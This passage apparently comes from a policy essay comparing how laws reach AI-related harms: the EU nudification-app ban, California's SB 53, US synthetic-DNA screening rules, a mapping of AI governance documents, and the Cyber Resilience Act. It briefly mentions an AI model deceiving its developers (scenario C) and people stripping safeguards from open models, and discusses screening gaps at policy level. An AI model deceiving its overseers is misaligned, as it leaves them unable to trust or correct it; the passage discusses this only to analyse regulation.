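If a man posts a real intimate photograph of a former partner, the US law covers it but the EU ban does not. If he instead makes a fake image with an app and keeps it to himself, neither law applies to him, but the EU ban applies to the app's provider. The two laws overlap only when someone makes a fake with AI and then publishes it, but they put duties on different people. A country with both laws would protect victims better than a country with only one.

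The choice of duty-holder also affects enforcement. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*, a company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. But NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) found that on 3 December, the day after the ban began, people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification websites. One day is too short to judge a law, but even a large fine does little to deter an anonymous provider that no European authority can find.

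App stores and search engines are much easier to find. On the day the ban began, the Commission used a separate law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep such apps off their services. That law covers large online services whether or not they develop AI. Britain also relies on platforms to address this harm, through its Online Safety Act, according to a Tech Jacks Solutions comparison of the three countries' approaches.

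### Two kinds of law on engineered pathogens

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers that exceed its computing threshold and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The law relies mostly on disclosure. It doesn't require models to refuse any particular request, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information from a model if people can easily find much the same information elsewhere.

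The law therefore reaches A only if the attacker uses one of the largest models, and only by putting pressure on that model's developer. It can't reach B. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have the same gap, although their lower threshold covers more developers.

Rules on DNA orders work through the supplier. On 5 November 2026 the US government issued a national policy on screening synthetic DNA and similar material, which 王 (2026) describes in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news report that draws on *Science*. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from government-approved suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers' identities and check orders for dangerous sequences. The rules replace a voluntary system and take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

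Whether an attacker used AI makes no difference here, but the source of the attacker's money does.

| Measure | A: pathogen made with AI help | B: pathogen made without AI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reached if the model is above the threshold | Not reached |
| US DNA policy, buyer with federal funding | Reached | Reached |
| US DNA policy, buyer without federal funding | Reached only if the supplier screens all its customers | Reached only if the supplier screens all its customers |

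The funding condition narrows the policy a great deal, since a terrorist is unlikely to have a research grant. It reflects the limits of what a president can do without Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that Congress could extend the policy to all other buyers, and that draft text already exists. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, quoted in 王's report, hopes that suppliers who have to screen some customers will screen them all.

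Melissa Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may also adopt screening to keep their access to American customers, even without a treaty. The United Kingdom, the EU and New Zealand are working on their own measures. Hopkins also finds that the industry supports written requirements, which makes sense because a company that already screens loses business to competitors that don't.

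Partial coverage can be much weaker than it looks. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), by staff of the funder Sentinel Bio, sets goals for 2030 that include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers, and 90% recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80% screen and nine in ten of those recognise a given sequence. An attacker who picks a supplier at random is caught 72% of the time, but one who knows which suppliers don't screen can order from one of them and never be caught. For this reason, another of the goals is to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers might let an order through.

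The policy's technical limits leave further gaps. It requires screening only for sequences of at least 50 base pairs, the units of a DNA strand. Esvelt warns that an attacker could order many shorter pieces from different companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University adds that people can alter a pathogen without ordering any DNA. The attacker who sent the anthrax letters in 2001, for example, needed no synthetic DNA. Gronvall therefore also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic as well as after A or B.

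### What AI governance documents cover

Comparing individual laws can't show which risks legislators as a whole attend to, but *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (MIT AI Risk Repository, 2026) covers more than 1,000 laws, bills, policies and other documents from CSET's AGORA archive. Researchers at MIT and CSET used a language model to judge how well each document covers the risk categories in the MIT taxonomy.

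| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security weaknesses and attacks on AI systems | Welfare and rights of AI systems |
| Governance failure | Risks from interactions among AI systems |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Loss of economic and cultural value of human effort |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

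Companies can fix most of the well-covered risks. A developer, for example, can secure a model or explain its decisions. It is harder to say who should do what about several of the neglected risks, including the centralisation of power. The MIT AI Risk Repository similarly suggests that coverage differs because some risks fit established legal concepts and available technical frameworks better than others. Legislators may therefore already be choosing risks partly by whether a remedy exists, even when they write laws about AI.

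The coding is too rough to rely on for the exact order. In a pilot described in CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, researchers compared five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the rest. The model tended to mark a risk as covered when a document merely used the language of governance. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map*, it misapplied the "governance failure" category so badly that no conclusions should be drawn from the category's high rank.

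Most of the documents in the archive are US government proposals in English. Many of these proposals never became law, and a bill that mentions a risk once may do little about it.

A more basic limit is that AGORA collects only documents about AI. A country's pollution law might restrict the power plants that supply a data centre, and its competition law might stop two AI companies from merging, but neither would appear in AGORA unless it dealt with AI. Low coverage of environmental harm or centralised power in AGORA therefore doesn't mean the law ignores them. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to start with a harm and look for every law that reduces it.

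### Where a remedy trigger leaves gaps

For D, such a search would turn up the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. Most of its duties apply from December 2027. Manufacturers must fix weaknesses in their products no matter who or what might exploit them. Under the Digital Omnibus, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements also counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. A remedy trigger widens the law's scope for D, as it does for B.

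Grouping by remedy would narrow what the law covers for C. If a country replaced its AI laws with rules on DNA suppliers, software makers and online platforms, it would keep some protection against A and D, but nobody would have to check a new model for deception. A remedy for C is best applied to the developer, so a sensible remedy trigger for C would also be a technology trigger. What that trigger covered would still depend on its wording. The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market or enters service, while SB 53 can require a developer to report dangerous deception by an unreleased model.

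Remedy triggers also leave out dangers for which nobody has a remedy yet, because a law can't require anyone to operate a safeguard that doesn't exist. A law can still require AI developers to search for unknown catastrophic risks, since it needs to identify only the developers.

In other cases the remedy exists but nobody is in a position to apply it. The US policy covers new benchtop DNA machines and encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy back old ones, so a machine already in a laboratory can keep making DNA without any supplier checking the order. Someone who downloads an open model and runs it at home can remove its safeguards, and the developer can't put them back. Volunteers who maintain free software outside any business mostly have no duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, although large companies may depend on their work.

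A legal duty might only persuade the volunteers to stop. Governments could instead pay for the repairs and for the return of old DNA machines, which would make a public agency responsible where no private company is. They have done less of this, even where a duty already exists. The US government assigned the National Institute of Standards and Technology to carry out its DNA policy, but Drew Endy of Stanford University, who welcomes the policy, says the funding is uncertain.
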